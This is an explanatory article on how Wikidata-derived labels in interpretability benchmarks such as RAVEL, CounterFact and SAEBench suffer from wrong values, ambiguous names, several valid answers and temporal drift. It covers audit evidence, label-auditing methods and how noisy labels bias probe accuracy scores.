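# Label errors, famous-entity bias and outdated facts in interpretability benchmarks built from knowledge bases

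## How does a knowledge base supply the correct answers for an interpretability test?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out which of these numbers carry which information. Simple facts about the world make good test material. A model that completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" must contain some information about Paris, and researchers still have to find out where that information is and what form it takes.

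To check a proposed answer, a researcher needs to know the correct output in advance, usually for hundreds or thousands of cases. Sometimes the researcher can calculate it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes two-digit addition as one of its tasks. For example, if an intervention removes the carried one from 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Other answers, such as which country Paris is in, have to be looked up, usually in a knowledge base, a structured collection of facts about entities. The best-known open knowledge base is Wikidata, which is hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation and edited by volunteers and automated programs. In October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. When a benchmark uses a value from such a source as the correct answer for an entity and an attribute, that value becomes a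 label.

### What a Wikidata entry holds

Every item in Wikidata has a page with a permanent identifier, and normally a name and a short description. Paris is Q90 and France is Q142. Names may repeat: one entry called "Elvis Presley" describes the singer, and another describes an album that bears his name. Only the combination of name and description has to be unique. (Wikidata's own term for the name is "label", which invites confusion; from here on, a label is always a benchmark's correct answer.)

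Each fact on the page is a statement made up of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Paris, country, France). Editors can add qualifiers that narrow the statement, such as start and end dates, and references that point to a source.

A property can have several values for different reasons. Barack Obama has two children, so both values are correct. A school may have one student count for 2012 and another for 2021, and only the later one is current. A river can have several recorded lengths because the length depends on how it is measured. Sources can also disagree. When they list several possible birthplaces for a person, Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single value* allows editors to keep them all and mark the most trustworthy.

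Wikidata marks each value with one of three ranks, which its *Help:Ranking* page defines. Editors give the preferred rank to the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, and the deprecated rank to values that contain known errors. All other values have the normal rank, which is the default and implies no judgement of accuracy. An outdated value that was once correct does not count as an error, so it keeps the normal rank and should have an end date. In a list of a city's mayors, the present mayor has the preferred rank and the predecessors have the normal rank.

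This system is of limited help with errors. Ranks compare a property's values, so a value with no alternatives normally keeps the default rank. If that value is wrong and no editor has noticed, it looks the same as a correct one. References do not rule out such errors, because they record where a value came from, and the source may be mistaken.

### From query to label

Benchmark makers usually run a query that returns many entities at once and then do some cleaning, rarely reading these pages one by one. Each step can introduce flaws.

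The test's maker starts with an entity type, such as "city". Wikidata arranges types in chains of classes, and one wrong link adds entities that do not belong. Wikirank's *FAQ*, from a ranking project at the University of Milan, reports that "Conspiracy theory" ranked first among theorems because Wikidata listed it under reductionism, and a chain of classes led from reductionism through "modeling assumption" and "lemma" to "theorem".

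A type such as "city" has far more members than most tests need, so the test's maker also has to shorten the list. A guide to Wikidata from the University of Freiburg recommends the number of Wikipedia pages about an entity as a good proxy for its popularity, and sorts German cities this way. Keeping only the top few hundred entities from such a ranking biases the test towards famous ones before it has any labels. Requiring a value for every attribute can have the same effect, because it removes entities with sparse entries, which are likely to be obscure.

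The next choice is the property, which has to match the prompt the model will later receive. "Country" fits "Paris is in the country of". "Language" is harder to match because a prompt such as "People in Paris speak" is about the language residents use, while a knowledge base may record the official language. In a city like Brussels, both interpretations give more than one answer.

The benchmark maker then reduces the property to one value. By default, a Wikidata query returns the preferred values if there are any, otherwise the normal ones, and never the deprecated ones. According to the developers' pages on Wikimedia Phabricator, these "truthy" results leave out qualifiers and references. A query for a city's mayor therefore returns one name if an editor has marked the present mayor as preferred, and otherwise every mayor on the list, without dates. In the tutorial *Statements with Qualifiers*,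 a query for the nine films of the Star Wars series returns 32 rows, since each film has several publication dates, one for each country of release. A benchmark maker who needs one label per film must pick a date by some rule or leave the film out. If the maker picks one, a model that gives another of the correct dates will be marked wrong.

The missing dates cause a second problem. sparqlmodel's *Wikidata excerpt*, a sample file of query results, lists Paris's population as 2,103,778 and its country as France, with no year for either. The country will probably stay correct for a long time. The population figure is already historical, but nothing in the file marks it as such. Wikidata's editors keep updating the live entry while the benchmark file doesn't change, so the two differ more over time.

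Finally, the benchmark's maker turns the entries into text. The identifier Q90 becomes the word "Paris", without the description that distinguished this Paris from others, such as Paris, Texas. This creates entity ambiguity, meaning that the name in the prompt fits more than one entity, so the label may belong to another one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of entity attributes, includes an example in its appendix. One of its sample prompts gives the time zone of Los Angeles as "America/Santiago", which is correct for Los Ángeles in Chile but wrong for the Californian city that English writers nearly always mean by the name. The pairing occurs in a demonstration that precedes the actual question, but the list of cities used for the prompt presumably contains it too.

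Values also become text, which creates a smaller problem. If the label is "United States" and the model answers "USA", a strict comparison marks the correct answer wrong. Huang and colleagues accepted a latitude or longitude within two degrees of the label and allowed variant transcriptions of a verb's pronunciation, but they compared the output directly with the label for most attributes.

### Probes, interchange interventions and knowledge edits

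Researchers put these labels to use in three kinds of experiment, and Paris and Tokyo can serve as the example for all of them.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that reads an attribute from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on texts that mention many cities, stores the activations at the last token of each city's name, and pairs them with labels, such as Europe for Paris and Asia for Tokyo. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the continent from the activations and tests it on further examples. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to produce an answer.

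A probe's accuracy depends heavily on what the researcher holds out for the test. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on one layer of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. On cities absent from the probes' training data, the probes gave the correct continent in 96% of cases, the country in 78% and the language in 60%. When the cities were the same as in training and only the wording of the prompts was new, all three figures rose to 100%. A probe can score 100% on familiar cities by memorizing each city's label, even if the label is wrong.

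An interchange intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on a source input, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and records part of its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a base input, such as "Paris is in the continent of", and overwrites the same part of the activations with the recorded values. If the output changes from "Europe" to "Asia", that part carries the continent or something that determines it. The researcher then repeats the swap with "People in Paris speak" as the base. If the model still answers "French" and not "Japanese", the part carries the continent separately from the language.

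One neuron usually helps represent several things, so many methods do not overwrite individual neurons directly. They first transform the activations, for example by rotating them into new coordinates, and then overwrite only a few of the resulting values. The overwritten part is called a feature, and the methods under test differ mainly in how they find it.

Unlike an interchange intervention, which lasts for one run of the model, a knowledge edit permanently changes the model's weights to replace one fact with another. After an edit that moves Paris to Japan, the model should answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, even if the question is paraphrased, and should still say that Lyon is in France. The researcher can choose any new value, but needs the knowledge base for the old value and for neighbouring facts that the edit should not change.

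If a model is changed so that it places Paris in Japan, it could reasonably be expected to place Paris in Asia too, since a country determines its continent. RippleEdits, an editing benchmark by Cohen and colleagues (2024), tests for consequences of this kind. In RAVEL, the expected answer remains "Europe", because a feature for "country" should change only the country. Both conventions are defensible, but the same output can pass one test and fail the other even when every label is correct.

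### How RAVEL scores an intervention

RAVEL contains five types of entity: 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, and smaller or similar numbers of verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least four attributes. Cities have six: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

Write *A* for the attribute under study, *E* for the entity in the base prompt and *E′* for the entity in the source prompt, so that *A* with the subscript *E* is the label of *E* for *A*. Let II(*M*, *F*, *x*, *x′*) be the token that model *M* produces on the base *x* when the researcher sets feature *F* to the value it takes on the source *x′*. The cause score is the share of trials in which the output becomes the source's label:

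$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(M,F,x,x') = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

The isolation score uses base prompts *x*\* that ask about some other attribute *A*\*. It is the share of trials in which the output remains the base's own label, averaged over all the other attributes:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^{*}\neq A}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(M,F,x^{*},x') = A^{*}_{E}\,\big]$$

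Here |𝒜| is the number of attributes that the entity type has. The final figure, which Huang and colleagues call the Disentangle score, is the plain average:

$$\mathrm{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\mathrm{Iso}(A)\,\big]$$

Suppose the target attribute is country, the other two attributes are continent and language, the base is Paris, and the source is Tokyo. After the swap, the model places Paris in Japan and in Asia but still gives its language as French. The cause score is 1. The isolation score is 1/2 because the language stayed the same but the continent changed. The average of the two scores is 0.75.

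The same arithmetic shows that a score of 0.5 means very little. An intervention that does nothing leaves France, Europe and French in place, so it gets a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, which average 0.5. An intervention that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect also averages 0.5, with a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. A perfect score may not be possible either. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may not store two attributes separately, in which case no method could find separate features for them.

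The cause score depends on the source's label, and the isolation score depends on the base's labels. Most of the methods also use labels to find the feature, so a wrong label can distort both the feature and its score. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a set of directions in the activations, and its training objective rewards directions that make the model output the source's label when they are swapped. *HyperDAS* (2025), a later attempt to automate the search, describes the same objective. Even methods that build their features without labels, such as sparse autoencoders (networks that re-describe activations as a large set of mostly inactive features), need labels afterwards to decide which features stand for "country".

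### Where the benchmarks get their labels

Several of the best-known fact benchmarks take their facts from Wikidata by way of earlier datasets. LAMA (Petroni et al., 2019) tests whether a model can fill in the missing word of a factual sentence. A large part of it comes from T-REx (Elsahar et al., 2018), which matches Wikidata statements to passages of Wikipedia. Elazar et al. (2021) took facts from that part of LAMA for ParaRel, which tests whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. Meng et al. (2022) then built CounterFact, a test set for knowledge edits, on ParaRel. An error that was in Wikidata when T-REx was made can therefore end up in CounterFact four years later, unless a filter removes it.

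The Relations dataset of Hernandez and colleagues (2024) covers commonsense, linguistic and bias relations as well as factual ones. Error rates from Wikidata could apply at most to the factual relations, and even there one would have to check where the data for each relation came from.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of people from activations. They took places around the world from DBpedia, a knowledge base that programs extract from Wikipedia, and American places partly from DBpedia and partly from a collection of census data. Their historical figures came from a dataset whose compilers relied on Wikidata.

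RAVEL is the benchmark most easily mistaken for one built from Wikidata, because its attributes closely resemble Wikidata properties. Huang and colleagues took the idea for their entity types from existing datasets, including Relations and RippleEdits, but collected the entities and correct values elsewhere. They cite a list of cities and time zones on GitHub, the official list of Nobel Prizes, a pronunciation dictionary, a dictionary of verb forms, a dataset of object colours and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They cite no separate source for a city's continent or language. An error rate measured on Wikidata therefore can't be used to estimate RAVEL's error rate, though the Los Angeles prompt shows that RAVEL's sources can contain the same kind of mistake.

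Later benchmarks reuse RAVEL's labels. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, takes two entity types from RAVEL. Cities are labelled with country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates with country of birth, field and gender. SAEBench keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model answered most accurately. In another SAEBench test, a probe recovers people's professions, but the input is a biographical text, so the test measures how well the model reads a passage more than whether it recalls a stored fact.

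MIB also includes a RAVEL task, on the country, continent and language of cities. Its other tasks are identifying which of two people received something, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions on the colours of objects and on school science. None of these depends on a table of entities and attributes, so errors in the city labels would not affect their results. Mueller and colleagues drop every example for which the model gives the wrong output without any intervention. MIB is now a commonly used benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a community competition that used it.

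The RAVEL task is still in use. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) measures the model's preferences over a list that mixes the values of all three city attributes, and for continent prompts the labelled value came first only 43.8% of the time. The correct continent was ranked against countries and languages in the same list, and the paper describes the model's preferences on this task as often diffuse, so this figure is not a count of bad labels. A model and a label can disagree because of the model, the prompt, the scoring or the label, and finding out which requires checking the label separately.

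### Three flaws

Label noise is the share of labels that are wrong or that give only one of several correct answers. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and in chemistry in 1911, so a test that lists only "physics" as her field marks the answer "chemistry" wrong.

A test has famous-entity bias when it over-represents well-known entities relative to the many entities that texts rarely mention. A few hundred cities chosen by their number of Wikipedia pages will include Paris and Tokyo but hardly any small towns, so a probe that works on these cities may not work on small towns.

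Temporal drift occurs when a fact changes but its label stays fixed. For example, the name of a city's mayor may be correct when the benchmark's maker queries the knowledge base but wrong after the next election.

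## How often are the labels wrong or ambiguous?

In two audits of labels taken from Wikidata, false values were a minority of the problems. More often the label was true, but other answers were also true or the name in the question matched several entities. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) looked up samples of facts from two tests of what language models know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) examined the Wikidata questions in its own test, which estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts the model can recall.

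### Four kinds of fault

A model's answer can be correct and still not match the label. The table sorts the reasons into four kinds, with examples from Li's audit.

| Fault | Example | Is the knowledge base wrong? | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Wikidata gives 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, and Wikipedia gives 2017 | Yes | Correct the label |
| Several valid values | The Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, and the label names one | No | Accept all of them |
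| Wrong entity | "In what year was Putnam founded?" fits a town in Connecticut and a county in Florida | No | Add a detail to the question |
| Contested value | Wikidata places Loaita Cay in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it | There is no agreed answer | Drop the question |

Li uses five classes because he separates errors in Wikidata from bugs in his own program. For example, Wikidata gives 1947 as the starting year of the George Eastman Museum, but his program had stored 1905, the year its building was constructed. The table combines the two because either one gives the benchmark's users a wrong value. The distinction matters to anyone inferring Wikidata's accuracy from a benchmark's errors, since some of those errors arise after the query.

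A value can also be wrong because the property means something slightly different from the question. For sculptures, Wikidata's "creator" property often holds the foundry that cast the bronze. Li found Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* attributed to the foundry Susse Frères, so a model that answered "Giacometti" would have been marked wrong.

### How many values are wrong?

Wiland and colleagues drew 100 random facts from the large version of their own test, which has 40,916 facts, and another 100 from T-REx, the part of LAMA that comes from Wikidata. They looked for each fact in sources other than Wikidata and could confirm 96 of those from their own test and 97 of those from T-REx.

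A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for chance. If *p̂* is the share of errors in a sample of *n* facts, a common formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval, with *z* = 1.96) is:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the unconfirmed facts count as errors, the BEAR sample has 4 errors in 100, which gives an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the error rate. In the large BEAR set, that is about 650 to 4,000 wrong labels. The 3 errors in T-REx give an interval of 1.0% to 8.5%, which covers almost the same range, so the audit can't establish which set has fewer errors. Wiland and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a significance test (p = 0.67). If the true rates were 4% and 3%, an auditor would need to check about 5,300 facts from each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Estimating a single error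 rate of 4% to within roughly two percentage points either way would take only about 370 facts.

The sample is even less informative about individual properties. The large BEAR set covers 78 relations (its term for properties), so 100 facts average little more than one per relation. A relation with half its labels wrong could easily go unnoticed.

The 4% also can't be taken as the error rate for Wikidata as a whole, because Wiland and colleagues had already removed relations they expected to cause trouble. These included a person's residence, which changes, and the material of an object, for which Wikidata often lists only the main components. They also favoured entities with Wikipedia pages in many languages, partly because editors are more likely to have checked those entries. For the smaller BEAR set of 7,731 facts, they added a minimum number of page views and a manual review. They expect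 fewer faults in this set but did not audit it separately.

Li's questions are about much more obscure entities. While looking for replacement questions, he compared candidates with Wikipedia and other sources, and the share that passed varied widely by property:

| Fact | Share that passed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None reported |
| Founding year | About 95% | The program picked another date |
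| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Contested territory |
| Director of a film | 67–100% | Several films with the same title |
| Founder of an organisation | 75% | An organisation instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | The foundry instead of the sculptor |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the original story |
| Headquarters | 25% | The company had moved |

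One of the wrong headquarters labels is for Roku, a maker of streaming devices. Wikidata still listed it in Los Gatos after it moved to San Jose in 2019. Labels like this were once correct, so the number of outdated ones depends on when someone checks.

These percentages are rough because Li mentions about 120 checks, an average of about twelve per kind of fact. By the formula above, twelve passes out of twelve are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 76%, and three out of twelve with anything from 9% to 53%. The order of neighbouring rows therefore means little, although the gap between founding years and headquarters is probably real. Some failures involve ambiguous names or contested places, so a 75% pass rate doesn't mean that a quarter of the values are false.

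The choice of property still affected the results. In four of the rounds where Li used a wide range of facts, between 62% and 72% of the checked candidates passed. When he kept only the seven types that had done well, 11 of 12 passed, and in a later round restricted to the most reliable types, all 18 passed. A benchmark maker can probably avoid many wrong values by choosing more reliable types of fact, such as asking about rivers instead of screenwriters, but the benchmark would then test a narrower range of knowledge.

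Research on Wikidata itself does not provide a better error rate. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) examined three signs of low quality: statements that editors had removed and never restored, statements with the deprecated rank, and violations of constraints, which are rules attached to properties (for example, a place of birth must be a place). The study found duplicate entities, missing statements, values of the wrong type and confusion in the class hierarchy.

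These signs help editors, but a benchmark maker cannot calculate the share of wrong labels from them. A default query leaves out deprecated statements, and removed ones are no longer in the data. Constraint violations can be harmless, and constraint checks can miss false values, such as a founding year of 2015 for a college that opened in 2017. Class errors, such as the conspiracy theory classed as a theorem, affect which entities are listed, not their values.

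Error rates from relation extraction datasets can also mislead. The task in relation extraction is to work out from a sentence how two entities are related. Dataset makers often label the sentences by distant supervision, which assumes that a sentence mentioning two entities expresses the relation a knowledge base records between them. If Wikidata lists London as Alan Turing's birthplace, a sentence about a lecture he gave in London would be labelled "place of birth". Bahrami and Yahyapour (2025), in *Re-Representation in Sentential Relation Extraction with Sequence Routing Algorithm*, blame noisy labels for part of their model's poor results on one such dataset, which is also called Wikidata. Labels like these can be wrong for the sentence even when the knowledge base statement is true. LAMA inserts the statement into a fixed template, so this kind of mismatch would not make its labels false.

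### Several valid answers

Wiland and colleagues also checked whether each sampled fact had more than one correct answer. 11% of the BEAR facts and 35% of the T-REx facts did. Here 100 facts per set are enough to show a difference, because the intervals (6% to 19% and 26% to 45%) do not overlap.

Many relations in T-REx can have several correct values. For example, in one LAMA prompt the model has to name a country that shares a border with Germany. The label is "Poland", so "Denmark" counts as an error.

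The two percentages also depend on which answers each test allows. BEAR has a closed list of options, builds one sentence for each, and checks which sentence the model assigns the highest probability. A second correct answer matters only if it is on the list. In LAMA, the model can choose any word in its vocabulary, so more correct answers can be marked wrong. If a model could answer freely on BEAR's facts, as in many interpretability experiments, the share of facts with several valid answers could rise above 11%.

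BEAR has such cases even though Wiland and colleagues designed it to have one correct answer per fact and excluded every relation that links many subjects to many values. These cases probably exist because Wikidata is incomplete. A filter can remove a subject with two recorded values, but it can't detect a second value that no editor has entered.

A question can also have multiple answers when it asks about a loosely defined role. Wikidata lists Sakae Tsuboi as the screenwriter of the film *Twenty-Four Eyes*, but she wrote the novel, and the director, Keisuke Kinoshita, wrote the screenplay. Li groups this case with organisations that have several founders, and has the language model that grades the answers accept any of the contributors. Many interpretability benchmarks accept only an answer that matches a single string.

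### Names that fit several entities

Li says ambiguous questions were the most common fault he found in his audit. His examples include "Norwich", which meant the town in Vermont, "St. Lawrence University", which meant the one in Kampala, and "Madonna and Child", the title of dozens of paintings.

Shared names are a particular problem for obscure entities, because a model is likely to assume the name refers to the better-known entity. If a question is about the founding date of a lesser-known Norwich, a model could reasonably give the date for Norwich in England, but the test would mark that answer wrong.

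Li made 119 changes after the audit: 4 corrected facts, 64 rewritten questions and 51 replacements. The rewritten questions add a detail, such as "the town of Putnam in Connecticut". The 119 changes are not a count of errors, because the hardest two tiers had originally asked only about founding years and Li also used the replacements to introduce other kinds of facts. More than 4 values were wrong, because he dropped some faulty questions instead of correcting them.

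The share of questions changed depends on how many Li checked, and his figures are inconsistent. The benchmark sorts its questions into seven tiers by difficulty. Li writes that he audited all 557 Wikidata questions in tiers 5 to 7. Elsewhere he assigns the 557 to tiers 3 to 7, but the counts he lists for those tiers add up to only 546. His full table of the released set gives 557 as the total for all seven tiers and 341 as the total for tiers 5 to 7. The 64 rewritten questions are 11% of 557 but 19% of 341. Li estimates that about 12% of the questions had an ambiguous name, which fits the larger total, so if he audited only tiers 5 to 7, the true share was probably higher. He also reports 4 corrected facts in one sentence and 5 in another.

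These figures come from one author's audit of his own benchmark. According to his acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his direction. An independent recount would make the figures much more useful. The examples are easier to trust because anyone can look them up.

Ambiguous names remained after these repairs. Li later ran an automated check that flagged a Wikidata question if at least two entries of the same type shared the name and the question gave no detail to tell them apart. It flagged 29 of the 557 questions, or about 5%. He also searched for namesakes of the 345 computer scientists in another part of the benchmark and flagged 59 of them, or 17%. Removing the flagged questions changed his size estimates for individual leading models by less than 5%.

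Checking for identical names misses some ambiguous ones. BEAR contains the statement that Ronaldo represents Brazil, which is correct for Ronaldo Luís Nazário de Lima, whose entry uses the short name. Llama 2 13B assigned 95% probability to Portugal and 3% to Brazil, apparently because it associated the name with Cristiano Ronaldo. An exact match would not find this ambiguity because Cristiano Ronaldo's entry uses his full name. Wiland and colleagues had also excluded overlapping names within a relation, but that did not remove this case.

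Sometimes the source contains records that mix up two people. Li took his computer scientists partly from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For sixteen names in the hardest tier, he found that no such computer scientist existed and that the profile belonged to a chemist, a virologist or another researcher with the same name. Adding "in computer science" to the question cannot fix these labels.

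*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced AmbER sets, which are groups of entities that share a name, with questions about each entity. The systems tested had to find the right document for each question, and they were about twice as likely to fetch a wrong one when the question concerned the less popular entity. The questions contain clues to the intended entity, so at least some of these errors can't be blamed on ambiguous questions. The study does not show how common shared names are in an ordinary benchmark, because every name in an AmbER set is ambiguous by design. But it does suggest that errors will tend to favour the more famous entity with the name.

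### Contested values and the overall balance

Contested values are mostly a problem for geography. Besides Loaita Cay, Li lists Cape Plaka in Crimea, which Wikidata places in Ukraine. Most states recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, but Russia has occupied it since 2014. Anyone building a benchmark of cities would likewise have to decide which country to list for Sevastopol or Simferopol. In a milder case, Wikidata gives the United Kingdom as the country of Mount Ashley, on South Georgia, although the island is an overseas territory and not part of the United Kingdom proper. Neither audit gives a separate rate for contested values, but such values are probably rare outside lists of islands and border regions.

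The most common fault depends on the entities and on how the test scores answers. In the T-REx sample, 35 facts had several valid answers and only 3 were unconfirmed. The BEAR figures show the same pattern, at 11 and 4. Among Li's obscure entities, shared names caused the most problems. Neither audit sorted a single random sample into all four kinds of fault, so they can't be ranked more exactly.

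Among interpretability benchmarks, the T-REx result is most relevant to CounterFact, which is derived indirectly from T-REx. The 35% figure is a reason to check CounterFact, but it isn't an estimate of CounterFact's label noise, because some of the facts with several answers may have dropped out in the intermediate steps.

### How auditors find faulty labels

The most direct way to check a label is to look up the fact in a second, independent source. This is slow, which explains the small samples. Wikidata and Wikipedia share much of their content, so agreement between them may only mean that the fact was copied from one to the other. When they disagreed about Makran Medical College, Li used Wikipedia's year.

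Looking up a value is also a poor way to find ambiguous names. A reviewer who opens the Wikidata page for Putnam, Connecticut, will find the right founding year and may see nothing wrong. To notice the ambiguity, a reviewer has to read the question without knowing which Putnam it means.

An easier method is to compare the answers of several models. Li put every candidate question to six models of increasing size and dropped it if a smaller model matched the label while a larger one did not. This removed about 15% of the candidates. Larger models are generally more accurate, so this pattern suggests a defective question. However, a small model can also match the label by a lucky guess, in which case the filter discards a good question.

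More seriously, the filter misses a wrong label when none of the six models gives the labelled answer, because there is then no reversed order and the question passes as extremely hard. Li found such questions in his own data. When he corrected the faulty facts, the questions moved from tier 7, which no model in the series had answered correctly, to tier 5. Models had been giving the right answers, but the wrong labels made the questions look harder than they were.

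Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more refined version of the comparison. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same table of results. In their version, the probability that model *m* matches the label of question *i* is:

$$P(y_{im}=1)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big)$$

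Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The floor *c* is the chance of matching the label by guessing. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely able model matches it, which should be close to 1 for a sound question.

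Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the founding year of Makran Medical College, and the label is the wrong year, 2015. Weak models guess, and about a quarter of them match the label if there are four options. Strong models choose 2017 and miss it. The curve therefore falls as ability rises. To detect this pattern, Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 0 and once at 1, and compare how well the two versions explain the results:

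$$\Delta\ell_i=\ell_i(d_i=0)-\ell_i(d_i=1)$$

Here *ℓ* is the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit. A positive difference means that stronger models are more likely to reject the label. To keep bad labels from distorting the ability scores, Land and Bikel first estimate those scores from questions on which the results agree with the general ranking of the models.

The evaluation covered 114 models and seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions. Of the 200 questions the method ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label. Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label reached 91.5%, and ranking them by disagreement among all the models reached 73.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving strong models more weight, and the statistical model adds 3.5 points.

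Some of the errors had passed unchanged from older datasets into newer ones, occasionally in many variants. The method flags suspicious labels but doesn't identify what is wrong with them, and its list contained more questions with no single best answer near the end.

The 95% should be treated with some caution. Land and Bikel used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide which labels were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models. The method looks for labels that strong models reject and uses other strong models to confirm the result, so an error that the models share could affect both steps. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged questions by hand, but they did not have experts check every question.

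Land and Bikel also removed 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer, since these provide no information about ability. On most of these questions, the models' answer matched the label. Land and Bikel analyse the rest, which included Li's wrong facts, separately because a label that every model rejects may be wrong.

None of their seven benchmarks consists of Wikidata facts, and the method would probably work less well on obscure ones because it needs some models that have learned the correct answer. If none has learned when a small college opened, their answers are guesses, and a wrong year in the label produces much the same pattern as a correct one. If the models have learned Wikidata's error from their training text, the strongest models' answers will match the wrong label. For a famous name such as Ronaldo, the method should flag the question, but a person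 still has to work out that the value is correct and the name is the problem.

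## What do wrong labels do to measured probe accuracy?

If a small share of the test labels is wrong at random, a probe's measured accuracy falls by about that share, and the better of two probes still tends to score higher. Errors that follow a pattern distort the results more because a probe can learn the pattern. It then scores higher by repeating the errors and may appear to find knowledge in a model's activations that is missing from the model's answers.

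### Random errors in the test labels

Let *a* be a probe's true accuracy, *e* the share of wrong test labels and *K* the number of classes. The probe's prediction can match the label in two ways. Both can be correct, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *e*) of cases, or both can be wrong and name the same class. If wrong labels fall evenly on the *K* − 1 incorrect classes, the second case has a share of (1 − *a*)*e*/(*K* − 1). The measured accuracy is the sum:

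$$\tilde a=a(1-e)+\frac{(1-a)\,e}{K-1}$$

Suppose a probe predicts whether a city is in the northern or southern hemisphere. If it is right 95% of the time and 5% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, which is 4.5 points below its true accuracy.

Collecting the terms that contain *a* shows what happens to comparisons:

$$\tilde a=\frac{e}{K-1}+a\left(1-\frac{eK}{K-1}\right)$$

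The first term is the same for every probe, so the gap between two probes shrinks by the factor in brackets. With 5% errors, this factor is 0.90 for two classes, 0.94 for six continents and about 0.95 for hundreds of countries. Two hemisphere probes with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 90.5% and 86%. Their expected order stays the same unless the factor turns negative, which requires an error rate above 50% with two classes. But the smaller gap is harder to detect. If a researcher tests each probe on its own sample, the faulty labels almost double the number of examples needed.

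The formula also implies that a perfect probe scores only 1 − *e*. If an audit finds that 5% of the labels are wrong and a probe still scores 98%, the probe has probably learned some of the errors.

In principle, we can calculate a probe's true accuracy from its measured accuracy and *e*, but small audits don't estimate *e* precisely enough. Wiland and colleagues found 4 unconfirmed facts in 100, which is compatible with error rates from 1.6% to 9.8%. For a two-class probe that scores 90.5%, the lower rate implies a true accuracy of about 92%, and the higher one implies 100%.

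Probes that predict a number, such as a latitude, are more sensitive to large label errors than classification probes are. Researchers usually score them by *R*², the share of the variation in the labels that the probe accounts for. Errors that average zero and are unrelated to the activations multiply *R*² by σ²/(σ² + σ²ₑ), where σ² is the variance of the true values and σ²ₑ is that of the errors. Suppose latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees and 1% of the labels are off by 70 degrees, roughly the difference between Los Angeles in California and Los Ángeles in Chile. An *R*² of 0.90 then falls to 0.83. In a classification test, mislabeling 1% of the examples would lower the probe's measured accuracy by about one percentage point.

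### Errors that a probe can learn

All of this assumes that wrong labels have nothing to do with the probe's predictions. Without that assumption, the difference between measured and true accuracy is:

$$\tilde a-a=P(\text{probe repeats a wrong label})-P(\text{probe is right and label is wrong})$$

For a good probe and random errors, the first probability is tiny. It can become the larger of the two if the errors have a pattern. Suppose the makers of a dataset guessed people's nationalities from their surnames and got 50 out of 1,000 wrong. A model's activations may well carry both the origin of a surname and the person's actual nationality, so a probe could use either. In this invented example, probe A has learned to read the nationality and probe B has learned to read the surname:

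| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 people with correct labels | 900 | 900 |
| Right answers on the 50 people with wrong labels | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong labels repeated | 0 | 45 |
| True accuracy | 94.5% | 90% |
| Measured accuracy | 90% | 94.5% |

The worse probe scores higher on this test. A larger test set would not help, because the labels for the added people would have the same kind of error.

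Li found that Wikidata credits one Giacometti bronze to the foundry instead of the sculptor. If several bronzes from the same foundry had this error in both the training and test sets, a probe could learn to predict the foundry and be scored as correct.

A probe can also memorize errors that have no pattern if the same entity appears in both training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can memorize by giving each distinct word in a large collection of English sentences a random tag. They then trained probes to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could do this only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag. A linear probe matched 71.2% of the random tags, and a small neural network with one hidden layer matched 92.8%. On real parts of speech, the two probes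 scored 97.2% and 97.3%.

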